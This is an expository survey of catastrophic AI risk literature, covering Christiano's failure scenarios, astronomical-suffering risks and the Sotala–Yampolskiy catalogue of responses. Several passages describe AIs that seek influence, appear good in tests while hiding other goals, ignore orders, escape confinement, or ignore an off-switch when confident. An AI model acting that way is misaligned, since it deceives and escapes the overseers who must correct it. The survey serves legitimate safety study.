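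A closed loop that supplied an entire economy would have to include energy, transport, repairs and much else, so it is unlikely to form by accident, and drift is more plausible. Alexander doubted both, mainly because he expected a superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before such an economy could develop.

### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a similar story on machine learning, in which developers train an AI by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. He described two failures that he considered the most important problems if nobody learns to build AIs that try to do what people want. He thought catastrophe would probably not begin with one AI taking its creators by surprise.

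The first depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. A campaign can use trial and error to find the message most likely to win someone's vote, but not the one that would best help that voter decide whether the candidate would create a society they want. Christiano assumes that machine learning will greatly improve the pursuit of goals that are easy to measure in the short term, and help much less with others. He also assumes that institutions will use it anyway, to pursue measurable substitutes for what they want. In his example, police forces will reduce complaints, and eventually the easiest way to do that will be to suppress them.

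The third premise is that people will lose the ability to fix problems. At first they will notice bad measures and replace them. Once the systems are too complicated to understand, people will need AI to fix them, and that AI will also pursue something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people "really will be getting richer for a while". Rivalry makes this worse, since countries that slow down fall behind, but the failure could happen without rivalry.

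The second failure is more sudden. Its first premise is that training may produce AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. The second premise is that tests may not remove these AIs, since a test for good behavior also rewards those that are best at appearing good. The third is that society will come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or cyberattack might then set off a series of failures in which AIs no longer gain anything by cooperating. This resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, but spread over many ordinary systems. The failure might also happen quietly, for example if generals gave an order and their automated army ignored it.

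Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. Many different goals would give an AI a reason to seek influence, which suggests that such AIs could be common. But training changes an AI gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to fake them.

Carl Shulman, who had worked on the race model, doubted that the first failure could last long. If AIs were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people could no longer do that, they would soon lose control completely. Christiano agreed that the period might be brief, but thought it was the last chance to prevent the outcome. The researcher Ben Garfinkel observed that institutions have relied on more and more such measures since the Industrial Revolution, while life has mostly improved. That is evidence against the first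 failure, though throughout that time people could still understand the systems they were correcting.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agents, people paid to act for others. An agent who knows things the employer doesn't can earn extra income called "agency rent", and the employer gets less than a perfect agent would provide. Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the business. If a manager diverts 10% of profits and profits rise from $1 million to $10 million, the owner's loss rises from $100,000 to $1 million, but the owner is still far richer.

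Hanson added that researchers had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be better off with more capable ones.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, answered with examples of real monarchs. Richard III deposed Edward V of England and probably had him killed. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya became king at about ten, and his chief administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom courts and competitors can punish. One reader replied that these examples don't show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, because advisers have deposed adult rulers too. Showing that would require comparing how often advisers deposed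 child and adult rulers. The reader is right that the examples don't establish the effect of a gap in ability, but Armstrong's point about punishment applies to rulers of any age.

Christiano replied that he did not expect unusually high agency rents. AIs could grow powerful on ordinary rents, and people could become richer in absolute terms while their share of influence over the future shrank. The serious harm would come later, if the AIs used their wealth against people. Economists' models don't cover that stage, since they measure how much an agent gains from a job, not what it does with the money. Most of the models also assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, so they can't show whether an AI would find a harmful action that nobody had considered.

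Hanson's last argument was that early work on AI risk was like worrying about cars in the year 1000. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that people would know more about the problem later. This argument is much weaker now that companies sell AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the same economic theory, together with the law of agency, to the risks those agents pose.

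### When slow change is a catastrophe

Suppose that by 2100 everyone has ten times today's income, and AIs run the companies, hospitals and ministries. Most people want to stop data centers from covering the countryside, and their governments pass laws against it, but the AIs that carry out the laws keep finding exceptions. No one can reverse course, because a country that switched those AIs off would lose its electricity and its hospitals.

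A gradual loss of control that kills nobody is not a catastrophe by Sotala's threshold, nor by Barrett and Baum's, which excludes mere loss of control. It might be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, if the loss of humanity's potential is both permanent and drastic. Christiano also compares the future with what it could have been. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would eliminate close to 100% of its value.

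How drastic the loss is depends on what people want. One of Grace's readers wrote that someone who had been given the Earth would not worry much about not owning the Moon. A small share of an enormous economy may be enough for people who care mainly about their own comfort, but it is not enough for people who care about what happens to the rest of the universe.

An irreversible change isn't necessarily catastrophic. Humanity could not give up farming without mass starvation, but few people call the adoption of farming a catastrophe. People can still correct particular mistakes in farming, for instance by banning a pesticide that turns out to be poisonous. The people of 2100 can't correct mistakes in the systems their wealth depends on, so if those systems began to cause deaths, people would have no way to stop them. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* later put this loss of the ability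 to correct mistakes at the center of its argument.

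## Routes to suffering on an astronomical scale

Some outcomes would be worse than losing control of the future, because a future could be worse than worthless if enough of the minds in it suffered. Sotala and Gloor (2017) catalogued routes to such a future in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They define a *suffering risk*, or s-risk, as the risk of severe suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

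Suffering could reach an astronomical scale mainly through space colonization. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity might eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a trillion of the minds around one star suffered severely, ten trillion minds would be suffering severely, more than 80 times the number of humans who have ever lived. In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires an s-risk to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, so even factory farming, which kills tens of billions of animals a year, does not qualify.

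An s-risk can occur without humanity dying out or permanently losing most of its potential, so it need not be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering? |
|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone within a week | Yes | No |
| An AI seizes power for good and fills the galaxy with tormented minds | Yes | Yes |
| The future contains 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones | No | Yes |

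*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes a future in which only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so humanity has realized nearly all its potential. In the conference talk *S-risks*, Daniel (2017) introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks, but conceded in a 2019 revision that some s-risks may not be existential risks.

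Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, the sufferers may be a small minority of a huge population. In a *net suffering outcome*, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, people with mostly miserable lives outnumber those with mostly happy ones among everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, might accept either of the first two outcomes if it led to more happiness elsewhere, but would never accept the third.

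### Suffering without a superintelligence

Two of Sotala and Gloor's routes need no superintelligence. The first is competition. Bostrom had pointed out that in a multipolar world of hard-working uploads, anxious or unhappy minds might be the most productive. Hanson expected uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on what is profitable also happening to be pleasant. They add that well-being requires many things to go right at once, and that people recover from bad events more slowly than they get used to good ones. As counterevidence, they cite a study that found slum-dwellers in Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect, though people can be satisfied with their lives and still suffer.

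The other route is technology that makes cruelty easier. A society might keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, or people might play war games against characters who can feel pain. Players already kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents in a single game, so the victims could far outnumber the players.

A superintelligence that became a singleton, meaning it had no rivals, could end the competition that rewards miserable workers and stop people from torturing simulated people. Sotala and Gloor thought that other kinds of singleton, such as a world government, were unlikely to arise soon. But the same power would let a superintelligence with the wrong values cause suffering that nobody could stop.

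### Suffering inside an AI's plans

Sotala and Gloor describe three ways a superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering.

*Suffering subroutines* are parts of an AI's own workforce that can suffer. Pain evolved to guide behavior, so it may be an efficient way to control a worker robot or a program. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore leave out happiness. Even an AI with classical utilitarian goals might accept such workers. If it believed Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for each second of delay in colonizing space, it might not wait for a painless design.

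*Mind crime* is Bostrom's term for mistreating minds that exist inside a computer. An AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in different situations to study human psychology, and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are, repeating the suffering of wild animals each time. People could also commit mind crime if a superintelligence gave them the resources. If it gave each of eight billion people a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and one person in a million were a sadist, sadists would control 8,000 galaxies.

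In a *flawed realization*, the AI's values are mostly right but contain an error that drastically changes the result. For example, an AI that learns values from human history might give too much weight to values that excused suffering, such as those of some Victorians who opposed anesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams.

Many of these ideas came from Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019). Tomasik argued that even a paperclip maximizer would produce more than inert paperclips, because it would need robots, engineers and experiments, some of which might involve suffering. The essay also discusses people spreading wild animals to other planets. Tomasik estimated a chance of about 70% that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting any happiness it created.

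Baumann later sorted s-risks by how the suffering arises:

| Type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal | An AI uses workers that feel pain |
| Agential | Someone wants to cause harm | A dictator tortures simulated enemies |
| Natural | No powerful agent is involved | Wild animals suffer on many planets |

If people carried wild animals to those planets, the suffering would be incidental. Baumann worried less about natural s-risks than about the others, because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. He also warned that his examples might account for only a small fraction of s-risks, because the worst might be ones nobody has imagined.

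### Threats between AIs

Sotala and Gloor list extortion as one of several causes of mind crime. Suppose one AI aims to prevent suffering and another aims to gain territory. The second threatens to create a billion suffering minds unless the first gives up a star. Giving in invites more threats, but if the first AI refuses, the second may carry out its threat so that others will believe the next one.

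Daniel treated conflict as a route separate from malice and accident. He illustrated it with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man wants an uploaded woman to work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The man uses her suffering to make her obey and doesn't value it for its own sake.

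*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) gives a reason to expect such conflicts even between very rational AIs. Both sides would prefer a settlement, but humans also go to war when a settlement would have left both sides better off. Suppose one AI considers an equal split of some resource fair, while the other thinks it deserves 70% because it contributed more. If each has committed itself to punishing unfair offers, they will fight.

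Conflict between AIs is a separate problem from alignment, since each AI might faithfully serve the people who built it. Compassion can even make an AI a better target for extortion, because threats work only against something it cares about. The Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, devoted its 2020 research agenda to cooperation and conflict, and that agenda still shapes its work on "safe Pareto improvements". These are ways of delegating decisions to AIs that leave all parties at least as well off as they would otherwise have been. For example, developers might train an AI to care as much about preventing some harmless event as about preventing suffering. An opponent could then threaten to cause the harmless event instead, and nobody would suffer if the opponent carried out the threat.

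### Why preventing extinction may not help

Daniel argued that disaster shelters and protection against pandemics make humanity more likely to survive but, to a first approximation, do nothing to improve the future that survivors create. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in a pandemic, and a surviving humanity has a 1% chance of causing astronomical suffering, the overall chance of such suffering is 0.8%. Shelters that halved the risk of extinction would raise that chance to 0.9%. Althaus and Gloor thought shelters might also make the future worse, because people who rebuilt after a disaster might have worse values and engage in fiercer arms races.

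A measure can also limit suffering while doing little to prevent extinction. Daniel's example is a superintelligence that always shuts down after a thousand years, which would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that.

Extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by a virus because the AI survives. If an indifferent AI would create workers that suffer, preventing its takeover could reduce the risks of both extinction and astronomical suffering. Extinction might also leave the galaxy to aliens. Tomasik supposed that colonization under human values would cause half as much suffering as alien colonization, but that there was a 50% chance that forces as bad as the aliens would take control of Earth's colonization. On average, colonization from Earth would then cause 75% as much suffering as alien colonization, so it would reduce suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving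 otherwise was above 75%. He found so high a chance hard to believe. He still opposed fighting space colonization, because its opponents would probably lose and he thought they could achieve more by bargaining for safeguards.

### An AI with nearly correct values

An AI with nearly correct human values is a harder case, because the work that makes its values nearly correct also makes human extinction less likely. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this a "near miss" and gives two examples. In one, an AI has a perfect formula for human values, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI creates whatever people would hate most. In the other, people ask for a universe of happy minds, but the AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. DiGiovanni describes a real sign error, in which a bug made an OpenAI language model maximize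 the poorly rated outputs it was meant to learn to avoid.

If nobody does any alignment research, the risk of a near miss is roughly zero, because no AI is aimed at human values. It is also zero if the research succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. Suppose research changes the odds like this:

| Type of AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 20% | 50% |
| Near miss | 1% | 3% |
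| Indifferent to humans | 79% | 47% |

If only the indifferent AI kills everyone, the research reduces the chance of extinction from 79% to 47%. But if the aligned AI causes no suffering, the research increases expected suffering whenever a near miss causes more than 16 times as much suffering as an indifferent AI does.

A measure that prevents extinction could increase s-risk, but nobody knows whether alignment research does so. A reversed sign could easily exceed the factor of 16, though the depressed minds might not. Developers can guard against a reversed sign with repeated checks and independent copies of the AI's goals. Tomasik noted that an AI with roughly human values might at least avoid causing the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximizer would have no inhibition against causing them. Sotala and Gloor expected alignment work to reduce s-risks in general, but also recommended fail-safes,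 such as a simpler goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety test. They also cited a proposal by Yudkowsky to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that a reversed goal would not specify what people consider worse than death.

### Can software suffer?

Most of these scenarios assume that digital minds can suffer. If they can't, suffering subroutines and mind crime are impossible, though people could still spread wild animals through space. Daniel replied that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle. That leaves open which programs would suffer, and Sotala and Gloor acknowledged that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

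The assumption that digital minds can suffer also weakens an argument by Althaus and Gloor. They called the prediction of astronomical suffering disjunctive because a powerful AI without compassion would cause such suffering if even one useful action involved it. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance if digital minds can suffer. If they can, the chance of at least one route occurring is about 18%. But if there is only a 10% chance that digital minds can suffer, the total falls to about 1.8%, and adding routes can never raise it above 10%.

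People could do serious harm by caring too little or too much about AI welfare. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that if people wrongly dismiss billions or trillions of sentient AIs, the suffering could exceed all that humans have ever inflicted. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) objects that concern for speculative artificial minds distracts from documented harms to people. That is a reason to watch how ethicists divide their time, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

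### How likely is it?

Hardly anyone wants a universe full of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument by Ben West that people are "not evil, just lazy": they farm animals cruelly because it is cheap, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. But efficiency could also favor suffering, as it has on farms so far. Shulman argued that future civilizations might build computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible. If pleasure and suffering took the same energy to produce, even a slight preference for kindness would lead to more happiness than suffering. This is a good argument against expecting suffering to outweigh happiness, but a minority could still suffer, and their number could be vast.

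In 2017, Daniel thought s-risks were not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni is more cautious, writing that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The case for working on them now relies more on how few people do so, and on the hope that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than achieving a good one. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019) also shifted from speculative scenarios to conditions that could make many of them more likely or more severe.

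### How much should suffering count?

Someone who accepts all these probabilities might still care more about preventing extinction. Althaus and Gloor expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, though they rejected estimates that the ratio would be a million to one. Suppose it is 100 to 1. A person who thinks ten units of happiness can make up for one of suffering will want humanity to survive, while a person who requires a thousand will not consider survival good in itself. Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for torture.

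One reply is that humanity should survive to work out which view is right. DiGiovanni responds that futures with astronomical suffering tend to be ones where people with typical human values have lost control, so there may be nobody able to act on the answer.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, avoids adding up happiness and suffering. It may be right to drive fast and slightly endanger pedestrians to save a passenger from chronic pain, but not just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The rule is attractive where some measure satisfies it, but much harder to accept if the only way to prevent extinction slightly increases that risk.

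Later writers are also less confident that alignment would solve the problem. DiGiovanni considers it neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI, partly because malevolent people could use an aligned AI. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) add the case of an AI that escapes human control but keeps the values people gave it, including the flawed ones. If it learned from a society that accepts factory farming, it might build factory farms on other planets.

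## Proposed responses to catastrophic AI risk and the gaps between them

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the only early catalogue that sorts its material by what people could do about the danger. They first published it in 2013 as an 82-page MIRI report with more than 250 references. The journal version followed in 2015.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey divides the proposals into three classes. Societal proposals call for action by governments, researchers or the public. External constraints restrict an AI from outside, for example by confining it. Internal constraints are features of the AI's design that give it the right goals or make it easier to control. Sotala and Yampolskiy evaluated each group of proposals and found serious faults in most of them.

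### What society could do

One option was to do nothing. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that this makes sense only to someone who is confident that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. (A few writers did hold the last view.) They compared AGI to asteroids. People generally consider asteroid defense worth studying, even though a high estimate of one civilization-threatening impact every 100,000 years implies a chance of only about 0.1% in the next century. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI was considerably more likely than that to arrive within a century. The comparison is a good reason to study the problem but doesn't help anyone choose a response.

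Hanson proposed controlling AGIs through law. If they respected property rights, people could live on their savings, as pensioners do, and would not need to care much about what the AGIs wanted. But AGIs might stop respecting the rights of people they no longer needed. The survey gives the example of British working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. The horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but it would not have paid for their feed. AGIs might also ruin people legally, by persuading them to make a series of bad trades.

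Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that Hanson's approach needs strong enforcement, and that humans could not enforce rules against much more powerful AGIs without help from other AGIs. The enforcing AGIs would need safe values, so the approach depends on solving the problem it was supposed to make less important.

Proposals for regulation ranged from review boards, like those that oversee medical research, to a treaty under which states would restrict or suspend dangerous research once experts agreed that there was reason for concern. Others wanted governments to fund safety research, so that it would advance faster than AI's abilities. The survey lists many obstacles:

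- A single country that refused to cooperate might cause a catastrophe.
- Secret AGI projects would be harder to detect than nuclear weapons programs, which need large facilities.
- Nobody had found a clear line between narrow AI and AGI for a law to use.
- Developers who thought the rules were pointless might obey only the letter of them.

Goertzel and Joel Pitt suggested that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. Human-level AGI might then arrive before diplomats finished negotiating a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation anyway, because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible scenarios and because international rules had worked for many other technologies.

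Another group of proposals would improve humans so that they could keep up with AGIs, most ambitiously by uploading human minds. Yudkowsky doubted that uploads would come before AGI. He compared uploading to enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers, which would be harder than learning the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747. The survey offers an opposing analogy, in which someone who doesn't understand architecture finds it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Sotala and Yampolskiy valued uploading mainly as a way to gain time. A team of uploaded safety researchers running at 100 times human speed could do a century of work in a year, but it would also have so much power that it would have to be extremely trustworthy.

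"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey" concluded that a complete ban on AGI was not viable. One supporter of a ban had cited China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s as precedents, but neither decision lasted. A more promising idea came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who observed that advanced computer chips come from a few expensive factories. Governments could regulate these factories, and nobody could build one in secret.

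### Limits from outside

A perfectly isolated AI would be useless because nobody could observe it, so any practical confinement is imperfect. According to the survey, most writers thought that external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would fail against a superintelligence.

Sotala and Yampolskiy still wanted researchers to develop cheap, ready-made confinement software. A team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, and its AGI might be limited enough for simple precautions to work. They worried that a team using the software might think it had done everything necessary.

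Other proposals would use AGIs to guard other AGIs. Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain in which people check an AGI slightly more capable than themselves, which checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. This is a conjunctive safeguard, because every link has to work. If a chain has ten links and each is independently 95% reliable, the chain works only about 60% of the time. Hall and Goertzel preferred a community of AGIs with similar abilities that police one another. The community could stop one AGI that went wrong, but not if most of the others had the same fault.

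### Safety by design

The survey classifies question-answering AI, or "oracles", as an internal constraint. The main fault of oracles is that their owners can easily turn them into AIs that act on their own, and often have reason to.

Some writers wanted to program an AI with an ethical theory. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics are too vague to program, and they conflict in many situations once someone defines them exactly. An AI that maximized happiness might rewire people's brains so that they felt only pleasure.

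In *value learning*, the AI starts with many possible descriptions of what people want and uses evidence to find the best match, so programmers do not write down human values themselves. Behavior is an imperfect guide to what people want, since a drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. Yudkowsky therefore proposed that an AI should follow what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that this idea was still vague and might take an impossible amount of computation. The AI would also have to behave safely before it had finished learning. They still thought value learning would be the most reliable approach if it could be made to work.

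A *human-like architecture* would copy enough of the human mind for the AI to acquire values as people do. It might be easier to build, but a small departure from the human mind could produce very different values. Humans also have a long record of abusing power. AIs with more efficient, less human designs might also outcompete human-like ones.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were more critical of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for good behavior. The method is safe only as long as people control the reward, and an AI that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. By then, Hibbard had withdrawn his proposal, which had prompted Yudkowsky's smiley-face example.

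Formal verification would require an AI to prove, before changing its own code, that the change would preserve its goals. The proof would be only as reliable as its assumptions. For example, attackers have broken software that used communication protocols cryptographers had proved secure. The survey still recommends attempting formal verification, which it describes as the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

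*Motivational weaknesses* make an AI easier to control without improving its values. Examples include Shulman's proposal for AIs that are easy to satisfy and making an AI care little about the future. Suppose an AI values each year's reward at half of the previous year's. A takeover that yields 1,000 units of reward after ten years of preparation is then worth slightly less to it than one unit today. However, an AI might still reach a distant goal through a series of short-term ones, and developers in a race might remove the weakness to make their AI more useful.

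Goertzel's "AGI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would watch for dangers, stop anyone from building a more advanced AGI, and hand over control after a set time. Defining its goals might be as hard as defining those of a less restricted AGI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising medium-term responses were regulation, merging with machines, confinement, question-answering AI and motivational weaknesses. For the long term, they chose value learning and human-like architectures, because they expected people would eventually need to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely.

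### Why one safe project is not enough

Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that avoiding catastrophe requires most AGIs, or perhaps "nearly all" of them, to be either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm, which they called a "frequently forgotten point". A proposal that covers only how one careful team could build a safe AGI is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't address the AGIs that others might build.

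If twenty projects can build an AGI and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%. If one project adopts a perfect safety method and the others ignore it, the chance falls only to 62%. If all twenty adopt a mediocre method that halves each project's risk, it falls to 40%. This is a strong argument for low-effort safeguards that a skeptical or hurried team would use, such as the ready-made confinement software.

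Three of the survey's medium-term recommendations are confinement, question-answering AI and motivational weaknesses. These could help a cautious team, but they do nothing to stop another team from building a dangerous AGI.

One secure project would be enough if its AGI could restrain all the others. The AGI Nanny and versions of Yudkowsky's proposal in which a single superintelligence takes control of the world rely on this. Karnofsky suggested that the first team with a question-answering AI might use it to become powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI. These plans concentrate power, so a mistake in the AGI's goals, or bad intentions in the team that controls it, would affect everyone.

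### Which routes the proposals leave open

The table compares the recommended proposals, as the survey describes them, with five routes from the catalogues. Each entry shows how a proposal would help if it worked, and a dash marks an empty cell.

| Response | Accident | Malice | Competition | Slow erosion | Voluntary release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Boards review risky projects | Bans and monitoring | Rivals follow the same rules | — | — |
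| Merging with machines | Uploaded researchers gain time | — | A faster team need not rush | People keep pace with AI | — |
| Confinement or question-answering AI | A faulty AI can do less damage | — | — | — | — |
| Motivational weaknesses | The AI gains little by attacking | — | — | — | The freed AI may still want little |
| Value learning or human-like architecture | The AI wants what people want | — | — | AIs in charge still serve people | The freed AI still has good values |

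Thirteen of the 25 cells are empty. Every row has an entry for accidents, but only regulation has one for malice, because a malicious developer would not use the other safeguards. The imbalance is partly deliberate, since Sotala and Yampolskiy chose to focus on AGIs that do harm despite their owners' good intentions. In his taxonomy soon afterwards, Yampolskiy ranked malevolent design as the most important problem. AGIs that police other AGIs could help against malice, but they were not among the survey's most promising proposals.

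The gaps under slow erosion are more surprising, because the survey begins its case for AGI risk with this route. Its proposals for regulation cover research into AGI, but not how much authority a company or government may give to a finished system. Regulation has no entry for voluntary release for the same reason.

The three entries in the bottom row are also not independent, because they all depend on giving an AI good values. If researchers cannot do that, all three fail.

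### What researchers took up by 2018

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, updated the survey after several organizations had published research agendas. They found seven groups of problems that appeared in more than one agenda or, in the last case, mattered to several organizations:

- giving an AI the right goals
- making sure that it keeps them
- getting it to accept correction
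- protecting it from attackers
- avoiding disasters while it learns
- understanding its decisions
- dealing with its legal, economic, political and military consequences

Only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to cover the last group. The new research therefore went mostly into preventing accidents, where proposals already existed. This work was still useful because the existing proposals had serious faults.

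One problem was that nobody could write down a goal for an AI without leaving loopholes. In a boat-racing game, an AI learned to go in circles and crash into obstacles instead of winning, because its reward did not quite match what its designers wanted. Researchers responded by having the AI learn the reward from human choices. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the AI's behavior and picks the better clip in each pair, and the AI learns to predict these choices. With a related method, an AI learned to play the Atari game *Bowling* from 15 minutes of human feedback.

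This approach combines value learning with reinforcement learning, which Sotala and Yampolskiy had rejected. It reduces the problem of specifying a reward, but an AI might try to influence the feedback it learns from. Everitt and colleagues report that checking the feedback against several sources greatly reduces its incentive to do so.

There was also progress on getting an AI to accept being switched off. One approach makes the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that stopping is better. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and stopping is worth 0. But if a person who knows the plan's value can stop it when it is bad, leaving the decision to that person is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average.

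The result changes if the AI is confident and the person makes mistakes. Going ahead is worth 8.5 if the AI thinks the plan is 95% likely to be good, while leaving the decision to a person who is wrong 30% of the time is worth only about 6.4, so the AI would rather ignore the switch. Researchers disagreed about whether this was a flaw, but it is a serious one if the AI's confidence is mistaken, because that is when people most need the switch.

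Preventing disasters during training proved harder. A standard game-playing AI made around a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, while it learned. Researchers used human examples to train a second program to recognize and block such actions. This program prevented every catastrophe in simple settings but only some in more complex ones.

Everitt and colleagues gave confinement and question-answering AI only a short passage in their 2018 review and left it out of the shorter conference version. They wrote that "public policy on AGI does not exist", since governments rarely treated AGI separately from AI in general. They also saw growing talk of an AI arms race between countries. Baum, whose work they reviewed, feared that regulation might lead researchers to look for ways around it. He preferred to build social norms that made researchers want to develop safe AI.

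### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Training language models on written principles is a partial successor to value learning. In Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and is then trained on the improved answers. The principles are explicit, like Asimov's laws, but the model learns from examples how to apply them. The survey's warning about tests still applies, because a model that follows its principles in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. The method also depends on who writes the principles, so it offers no protection against a malicious developer.

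Regulation has moved further than the survey predicted, though mostly through voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that President Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legal obligations, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes it as "morally binding", with scope for federal legislation later.

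The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the deadlines that the White House announced in December after meeting SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce a process for internal controls by that date, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, minimum standards for these controls are due, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

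Outside audits can catch accidents that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. Shared deadlines also help a little with competition, since no signatory falls behind the other five by complying. But the accord covers only its six signatories, so it falls short of the survey's "nearly all" requirement. The announced controls cover how models behave but not how much authority customers give them, so they do little about slow erosion or voluntary release.

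Bills before the US Congress would regulate advanced AI. Such laws could bind American companies that refuse to make voluntary promises, but a developer in another country could still ignore them. Sotala and Yampolskiy identified this obstacle for any national rule.

Leaders of AI laboratories have also called for the industry to pace its development. This addresses competition directly, but a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. An agreement between countries would need some way to detect cheating without exposing military or commercial secrets. Shulman had suggested using AIs as inspectors that could examine everything but report only violations. Both sides would first have to trust the inspectors, which would require a reliable way to show that an AI is safe.

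## Whether the catalogues showed that catastrophe is overdetermined

Those proposals leave many routes to catastrophe open, but each may still be unlikely. Readers can easily confuse the claims that several routes are possible, that blocking one of them is not enough, and that catastrophe is likely. Suppose a house has old wiring and a faulty stove. Either could start a fire, and repairing the stove would not make the wiring safe, but the chance of a fire this year might still be only 1%.

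Sotala claimed that several routes to catastrophe are possible and that blocking one is not enough. In the 2018 chapter, Sotala took this approach from computer security, where specialists look for ways an attacker could break a system instead of trusting a plausible design. A specialist who finds ten weaknesses has not estimated the chance that anyone will exploit them, and Sotala concluded that people would still have to judge separately how plausible each route is.

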